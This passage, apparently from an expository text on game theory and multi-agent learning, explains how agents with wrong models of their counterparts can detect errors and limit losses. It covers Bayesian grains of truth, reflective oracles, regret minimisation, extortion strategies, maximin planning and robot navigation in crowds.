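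Agents already pay one another real money with few protections. Mao and colleagues report that agents on one platform made over $3 million in transactions with no escrow (a third party holding the payment until delivery) and no check that the buyer got what it paid for. That figure comes from the designers of a proposed standard for such trades, and nobody has audited it.

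## Ways to notice a wrong model and limit the loss

Holding a payment in escrow protects a buyer even if its agent has badly misjudged the seller. Designers can also change the agent so that it considers more kinds of counterpart, checks its model during play, learns in a way that limits its losses against any opponent, or plans for the worst case. These changes apply more widely than re-solving a poker hand, which needs exact rules, or keeping a Diplomacy program close to human play, which needs thousands of human games.

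### Considering more kinds of counterpart

A Bayesian agent needs little extra data to consider more hypotheses. If the agent gives the true type a starting probability of w, the probability it assigns to any sequence of moves is at least w times what the true type assigns. The log of the probability it assigns to the actual moves is therefore at most ln(1/w) below the true type's, however long the game lasts. With a million types that start out equally likely, the limit is 13.8 nats. The coin guesser whose list left out the fair coin falls short by more than that after about 160 rounds, and the gap keeps growing.

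The agent's list of hypotheses doesn't need to contain the exact truth. An agent that allows every bias between 0 and 1 gives zero probability to a bias of exactly 0.5, but it still learns to predict a fair coin because it gives weight to biases very close to 0.5. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since the agent has to update every hypothesis after each move and then find a plan that does well against the whole mixture.

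The problem is harder when the counterpart is also learning. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved that Bayesian updating in a repeated game eventually leads to accurate predictions of future play if each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give some weight to the strategies the others actually use. If players also choose the best reply to their beliefs, they end up playing approximately as they would in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. A strategy here is a complete plan that covers every possible history, so a counterpart can change its moves as it learns and still be following one fixed strategy.

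Some small lists of strategies meet this condition. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some unknown round, or until somebody defects, and to defect forever after that. The best reply is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect for good. That plan is on the list, so each player's list contains what the other will do. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that adding tit-for-tat changes the best reply to one that is not on the longer list. Considering one more strategy may therefore leave two players unable to represent each other.

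### Players that cannot predict each other

Matching pennies shows why the condition is difficult to meet. Suppose each player believes that the other tosses a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. Each will almost always expect one side to do better and will show that side with certainty. Neither player tosses a coin, so each falls outside the other's model. From 1997 onwards, John Nachbar showed that the same problem arises in many repeated games, where it is hard to find any plausible family of beliefs that contains the best replies to those beliefs.

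*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) went further by allowing any beliefs and any method of learning. In its example, two people play matching pennies every day. B buys A an ice cream cone if both show heads and a milk shake if both show tails. If they differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips, depending on who showed heads. Neither knows how much the other likes each prize.

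If A confidently predicts that B will show tails, A shows tails. But if B predicts well, B foresees this and shows heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. Both can therefore predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random. A strictly rational player does so only when it expects exactly the same payoff from heads and tails.

Foster and Young suppose that B, after ten rounds, gives A a 12.7 percent chance of showing heads. For B to be indifferent, the following must hold exactly:

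0.127 × value(buy cone) + 0.873 × value(eat chips) = 0.127 × value(drink coke) + 0.873 × value(buy shake).

B's values for the prizes could be any numbers within some range, but only finitely many predictions are possible after ten rounds, so the probability that the two sides of the coin balance exactly is zero. This holds in every other round too, so somebody keeps predicting badly. Foster and Young show that planning ahead doesn't solve the problem, and conclude that some predictions will be substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time". An observer might miss these errors, because each side of the coin can still come up about as often as in equilibrium.

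The theorem depends on players always choosing the better option, however small the difference. A player who tossed a coin whenever two options were within a cent of each other would lose at most a cent a round, and an opponent could then learn the probability of each choice. The theorem is therefore a better guide to the limits of exact reasoning than to how badly practical agents must do.

### Programs that ask about themselves

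If two programs try to predict each other by running each other's code, neither ever finishes. Leike and colleagues avoid this loop with a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that provides information about what programs will do. A program can use the oracle to check whether another program will output 1 with a probability above, say, 50 percent, even if that other program also uses the oracle.

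The oracle avoids a paradox by answering at random when the true probability is exactly the one in the question. Otherwise, a program could query the oracle about which of two outputs it is more likely to produce and then produce the other, making either answer wrong. If the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program produces each output half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

Leike and colleagues used this idea to construct a class of strategies that contains every strategy an ordinary program can follow, along with the best replies to beliefs about the class. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) completed the argument for the Bayesian players in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Foster and Young's objection doesn't apply, because the oracle can shift the players' beliefs until two options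 are exactly equal in value, and the prizes can no longer be arbitrary real numbers.

The class is "limit-computable", meaning that a program can keep revising its output and eventually get as close to the truth as anyone could want, but nobody can tell when it has. For example, a program could check whether another program ever stops by running it and answering "no" until it does. The answer will eventually be right, but someone who sees a "no" after a year still can't rely on it. This makes limit-computability of little practical use to a trading agent that must respond within a second and needs to know how accurate its answer is at that moment.

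The players must also use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify this assumption in reality, though they speculate that a shared culture might play a similar role. Agents from different companies would have no obvious reason to resolve their circular predictions the same way.

Even a grain of truth may not be enough if the agent also has to learn how its environment works. An agent that believes an unfamiliar marketplace will probably empty its account never trades there, so it never finds out whether it was right. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts as if it were true for a while, and then draws again. This makes the agent explore enough to learn, and such agents converge on approximate equilibrium play. But the guarantee is relative to the best the agent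 could still do from its current position, so an agent that has already emptied its account can satisfy it.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that also predict their own actions. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy, it expects the copy to cooperate if it does, so it can have a reason to cooperate. Its predictions are reliable only if its beliefs contain a grain of truth, and Meulemans and colleagues again use reflective oracles to provide one.

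### A proof for agents that reason

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, models language-model agents that each consider a finite set of strategies their counterpart might be following. Each agent updates the probabilities of these strategies as the game goes on, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and plays the best reply to it. Kang argues that this describes language models better than exact maximisation does. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, agents without special training eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game.

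The proof requires the agent's model class to include the counterpart's true strategy, so it leaves open what happens when an agent meets a counterpart it cannot represent. It also excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies, where players have the most trouble predicting each other.

The experiments don't settle this either. In each run, two copies of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-27B using the same method played one of five games at least 200 times. The games included the prisoner's dilemma and one in which a seller could cheat on quality. A simple method that predicted the counterpart's next move and responded to it was enough to reach some kind of equilibrium play in all five.

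The agents with menus followed a particular cooperative pattern in at least 99.5 percent of late rounds, while the simpler agents never did. When the agents had to learn their payoffs from noisy results, those with menus followed it in 73 to 79 percent of late rounds and the simpler agents in at most 15 percent. But the prompt described the pattern and told each agent to expect its counterpart to follow it. The results show that the agents can carry out a plan when both have the right expectations, which is much easier than dealing with a stranger.

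Kang's proof for the experimental menus relies on deterministic strategies, where a single wrong prediction eliminates a strategy. A counterpart that follows none of them could eliminate every strategy on the menu, leaving Bayes' rule with nothing to update. Giving each strategy a small chance of error would prevent this, but the agent might then become certain of whichever wrong strategy fits best.

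### Checking the model during play

An agent that has ruled out every type on its menu at least knows that its model is wrong. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy designed a test that can give a similar warning when the model predicts probabilities. At each point in the game, the agent draws an imaginary move from the type it believes it is facing. It scores the real and imaginary moves in the same way, and learns during play how much the two sets of scores would differ by chance. If they differ by much more than that, the agent rejects the type, even if it has no better one in mind.

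The error rates depend on how much evidence the agent has and where it sets the cut-off. Suppose it believes a coin has a 0.7 chance of heads, and rejects this after 50 tosses if it has seen 28 heads or fewer, or 42 or more. It will reject a correct model about 4 percent of the time and fail to reject a fair coin about 16 percent of the time. After 100 tosses, with cut-offs at 60 and 80, it will still reject a correct model about 4 percent of the time, but the chance that it fails to reject a fair coin drops to 2 percent.

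An agent that repeats such a test after every toss risks a false alarm each time. If it keeps using the same 4 percent cut-off, it will eventually reject even a correct model. Stricter cut-offs prevent this, but the agent then takes longer to detect a wrong model.

The choice of score also matters. Suppose the agent models its opponent as a fair coin and scores each result by the probability the model gave it. Heads and tails both score 0.5, so an opponent who always shows heads passes the test. Counting heads would expose that opponent, but a different opponent could pass that test.

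Suppose an agent bets on heads every round against an opponent it believes shows heads 70 percent of the time. In every ten rounds, seven have a stake of $1 and three have a stake of $5. The opponent shows heads in the $1 rounds and tails in the $5 rounds. The agent expects to win an average of $8.80 every ten rounds but loses $8. The share of heads is still 70 percent, so an agent that checks only that share won't detect the problem.

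Adding a test of winnings would reveal this pattern, although an opponent who knew about the test could look for another gap. Some errors would pass both tests. For example, the trading buyer that offers $20 at its Berk–Nash equilibrium earns exactly what it expects. An opponent can also behave as expected until a decisive moment, when a warning comes too late, as it often did for KataGo.

Once a test has rejected its model, the agent needs another way to act. A poker program can return to near-equilibrium play, and a trading firm can stop trading, much as an exchange halts trading when a circuit breaker is triggered. The agent can also adopt a new hypothesis. Foster and Young showed in 2003 that players who replace rejected hypotheses, and who choose nearly best replies rather than exactly best ones, can be close to equilibrium most of the time, even with no prior knowledge of each other's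 strategies or payoffs. However, searching at random for a new hypothesis can take a very long time, and a real counterpart may leave or change first.

### Keeping regret low

An agent can also protect itself without deciding what kind of counterpart it faces. External regret is the amount by which the best single action, chosen with hindsight and repeated in every round, would have beaten what the agent actually did. If x_t is the agent's action in round t, y_t is the opponent's and u is the agent's payoff, then after T rounds

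regret = max over a of Σ u(a, y_t) − Σ u(x_t, y_t).

The matching pennies learner from earlier was $1,000 behind after 1,000 rounds. Its opponent had shown each side half the time, so the learner would have broken even by always showing heads. Its regret was therefore $1,000.

A method called Hedge would have done much better. It shows each side at random, with odds that depend on what the two sides would have earned so far. With the best setting for a game of this length, if heads would have earned $20 more than tails, it shows heads about 68 percent of the time. Its expected regret is at most

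√(2 × 1,000 × ln 2) ≈ $37.

This holds even if the opponent knows the method and every earlier move, as long as it can't see the current choice in advance. One of the two fixed choices always at least breaks even in this game, so the agent's expected loss is also at most $37. Over longer games, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

But regret is calculated as if the opponent's moves would have been the same whatever the agent did. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when only one player defects, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating against either move. An agent that cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner therefore has a regret of 1 per round, although it earns 3. To keep its regret low, an agent has to defect almost every round, so its partner defects too and the agent earns about 1 per round.

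*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that an opponent can profit by changing its behaviour in phases. The following game works similarly. The learner's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Learner picks A | Learner picks B | Learner picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays up | 0.1, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Opponent plays down | −1, 0 | 1, −2 | 0, 2 |

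The learner always picks the option that would have earned the most so far. The opponent plays up for 500 rounds, so the learner picks A. By then A would have earned 50, B would have lost 500, and C would have earned nothing. The opponent then switches to down. A loses its lead after 50 rounds, and the learner moves to C. B is now the best choice in every round, but its earlier losses keep its total below C's until the game ends.

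The opponent earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, or 900 in total. No fixed mixture of up and down could have earned it more than zero on average once the learner had adapted. The learner earns zero overall, as would an agent that always picked B or always picked C, so the learner's regret is zero even though it missed 450 points at the end. Hedge randomises instead of always picking the leader, but its results approach this outcome as games get longer.

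Auctions have the same weakness. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) reports that if a bidder uses certain low-regret algorithms, the auctioneer can take the entire value the bidder would have gained.

A stricter measure, swap regret, would expose the problem. It measures how much more the agent would have earned by replacing one action with another every time it used the first. In the example, replacing every C with B would have earned 450 more. An agent that keeps its swap regret low can't be manipulated in this way, but it may need more rounds to learn, and it still defects against a partner who would have rewarded cooperation.

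### Extortion

A learner that notices how its counterpart responds can still be exploited. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can force a fixed relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. They called one group of these strategies extortion.

With the payoffs used above, one extortion strategy is very simple. The extortioner cooperates 60 percent of the time after the other player has cooperated, and never after the other player has defected. If the other player cooperates in a share c of rounds, the extortioner cooperates in a share 0.6c over the long run. In this game, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other 3, compared with 1 point each if both defect. The average payoffs are therefore

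extortioner: 1 + 3c − 0.6c = 1 + 2.4c

other player: 1 − c + 1.8c = 1 + 0.8c.

An extortioner's opponent earns more the more it cooperates, so a learner that adjusts its play to increase its own earnings will come to cooperate every time. The learner then receives 1.8 points and the extortioner 3.4, whereas two players who cooperated fully would each receive 3. Compared with the 1 point each would get from constant defection, the extortioner gains three times as much as the learner.

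This victim may understand the extortioner's rule perfectly and still accept the terms, because its model leaves out the possibility that the extortioner might change the rule if the victim refused to cooperate. Press and Dyson compared this to an ultimatum, where one side offers an unequal split and the other can reject it, leaving both worse off. Refusing works only if the extortioner is also willing to adapt. If it never changes its rule, the victim loses 0.8 points per round by refusing.

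Low-regret agents resist this kind of extortion because they defect anyway, which leaves both players with about 1 point. Two extortioners also end up defecting against each other. The small language model that Garcia Segura and colleagues steered earned almost nothing in the same game, less than Press and Dyson's victim.

### Preparing for a list of opponents

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues look for a learning algorithm that takes an opponent's incentives into account and leaves the agent best off. The agent knows its own payoffs and has a list of the opponent's possible payoff functions, with a probability for each. The agent commits to an algorithm, and the opponent, who knows the algorithm, chooses the sequence of moves that maximizes its own payoff.

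To simplify the analysis, we can treat each algorithm as a menu of long-run outcomes from which the opponent chooses. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, an agent that cooperates only as long as its opponent does puts mutual cooperation on the menu, and an opponent that cares about its long-run average payoff will choose it. The best menu gives each kind of opponent an attractive option that is also good for the agent.

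A computer can efficiently find the best algorithm among those with low regret. The agent offers each kind of opponent a suitable outcome and switches to a method with low swap regret if the opponent departs from that outcome. If the opponent isn't one of the kinds it planned for, the agent may offer a poor set of outcomes, but the regret guarantee still applies.

Without the low-regret requirement, the agent can sometimes earn more, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where it could earn 3 instead of about 1. But the search is harder. For a game with m actions for the agent and n for the opponent, k possible opponents and a permitted error of ε, the time needed is

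(mnk/ε)^O(min(mn, k)).

That is manageable if either the game or the list is small. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove that a central step of the calculation is NP-hard, so a fast method for large games with long lists is unlikely. Their setting makes the task easier in another way, because both players see the exact probabilities behind each other's choices after every round. In a real negotiation, an agent sees only the other side's offer.

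### Planning for the worst case

An agent with no confidence in its probabilities can use a maximin strategy, which gives the best result in the worst case:

max over x of ( min over y of u(x, y) ).

In a two-player zero-sum game, the maximin strategy is the equilibrium strategy. In other games, an agent that plays it guards against the worst the counterpart could do, even when the counterpart has no reason to do it. In chicken, for example, an agent that goes straight risks a crash and the loss of 5 points, so the maximin choice is always to swerve, which guarantees at least 1 point. A counterpart who notices this can go straight every time and earn 3.

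The worst case is less severe when an agent considers only a limited set of opponents. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that does nearly as well as possible against the worst opponent on its list. It starts with optimistic assumptions about what it can achieve and, if play shows they were impossible, restarts with slightly more cautious ones. Unlike the regret guarantees, this protection depends on the opponent being on the list.

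Without such a limit, caution can stop an agent from acting at all. A buyer that can't rule out that a used car is worthless will never buy one, even when the car is good, because keeping its money has the best worst case.

### The robot in the crowd

Robots freeze for a similar reason, even when they plan with probabilities rather than the worst case. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause, 2010) described the problem. A typical planner predicts where each person might walk, with less certainty further into the future, and rejects any path with too high a risk of collision, so the robot stops when no path is left.

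Suppose a robot 60 centimetres wide is moving along a corridor 4 metres wide. Two people are walking towards it, one a metre from the left wall and the other a metre from the right, and they will meet it in three seconds. Each person takes up 30 centimetres on either side of their centre line. To set a danger zone around each person, the robot adds 40 centimetres to each side for every second it looks ahead, so at three seconds each zone extends 1.5 metres on either side. Together the zones cover the whole corridor, and the robot stops, although the people would leave a gap of 1.4 metres between them if they kept walking straight.

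Better prediction would solve this case, but it may not be enough in a denser crowd. If four people walk side by side with their centre lines a metre apart, the gaps between them are 40 centimetres wide. A robot that knew exactly where they would walk if it weren't there would still find no way through. But the two people in the middle could each move 10 centimetres aside to let it through, opening a gap just wide enough.

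Trautman and Krause's solution is to predict the robot's path and everyone else's together. Their model assigns low probability to combinations in which any two paths come too close, so it predicts that people and the robot will make room for each other. The robot then follows its own part of the most likely combination. Combinations in which people move slightly and the robot passes between them can now be likely, so the robot can have a path through.

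Trautman and colleagues later tested this approach in 488 runs through real crowds. In crowds of about one person per square metre, a version of the cooperative planner did about as well as a human operating the robot by remote control. A cautious planner whose model wrongly left out cooperation was slower and behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

The cooperative planner relies on people making room, but someone looking at a phone may not, so a robot using this planner still has to move slowly enough to stop in time.
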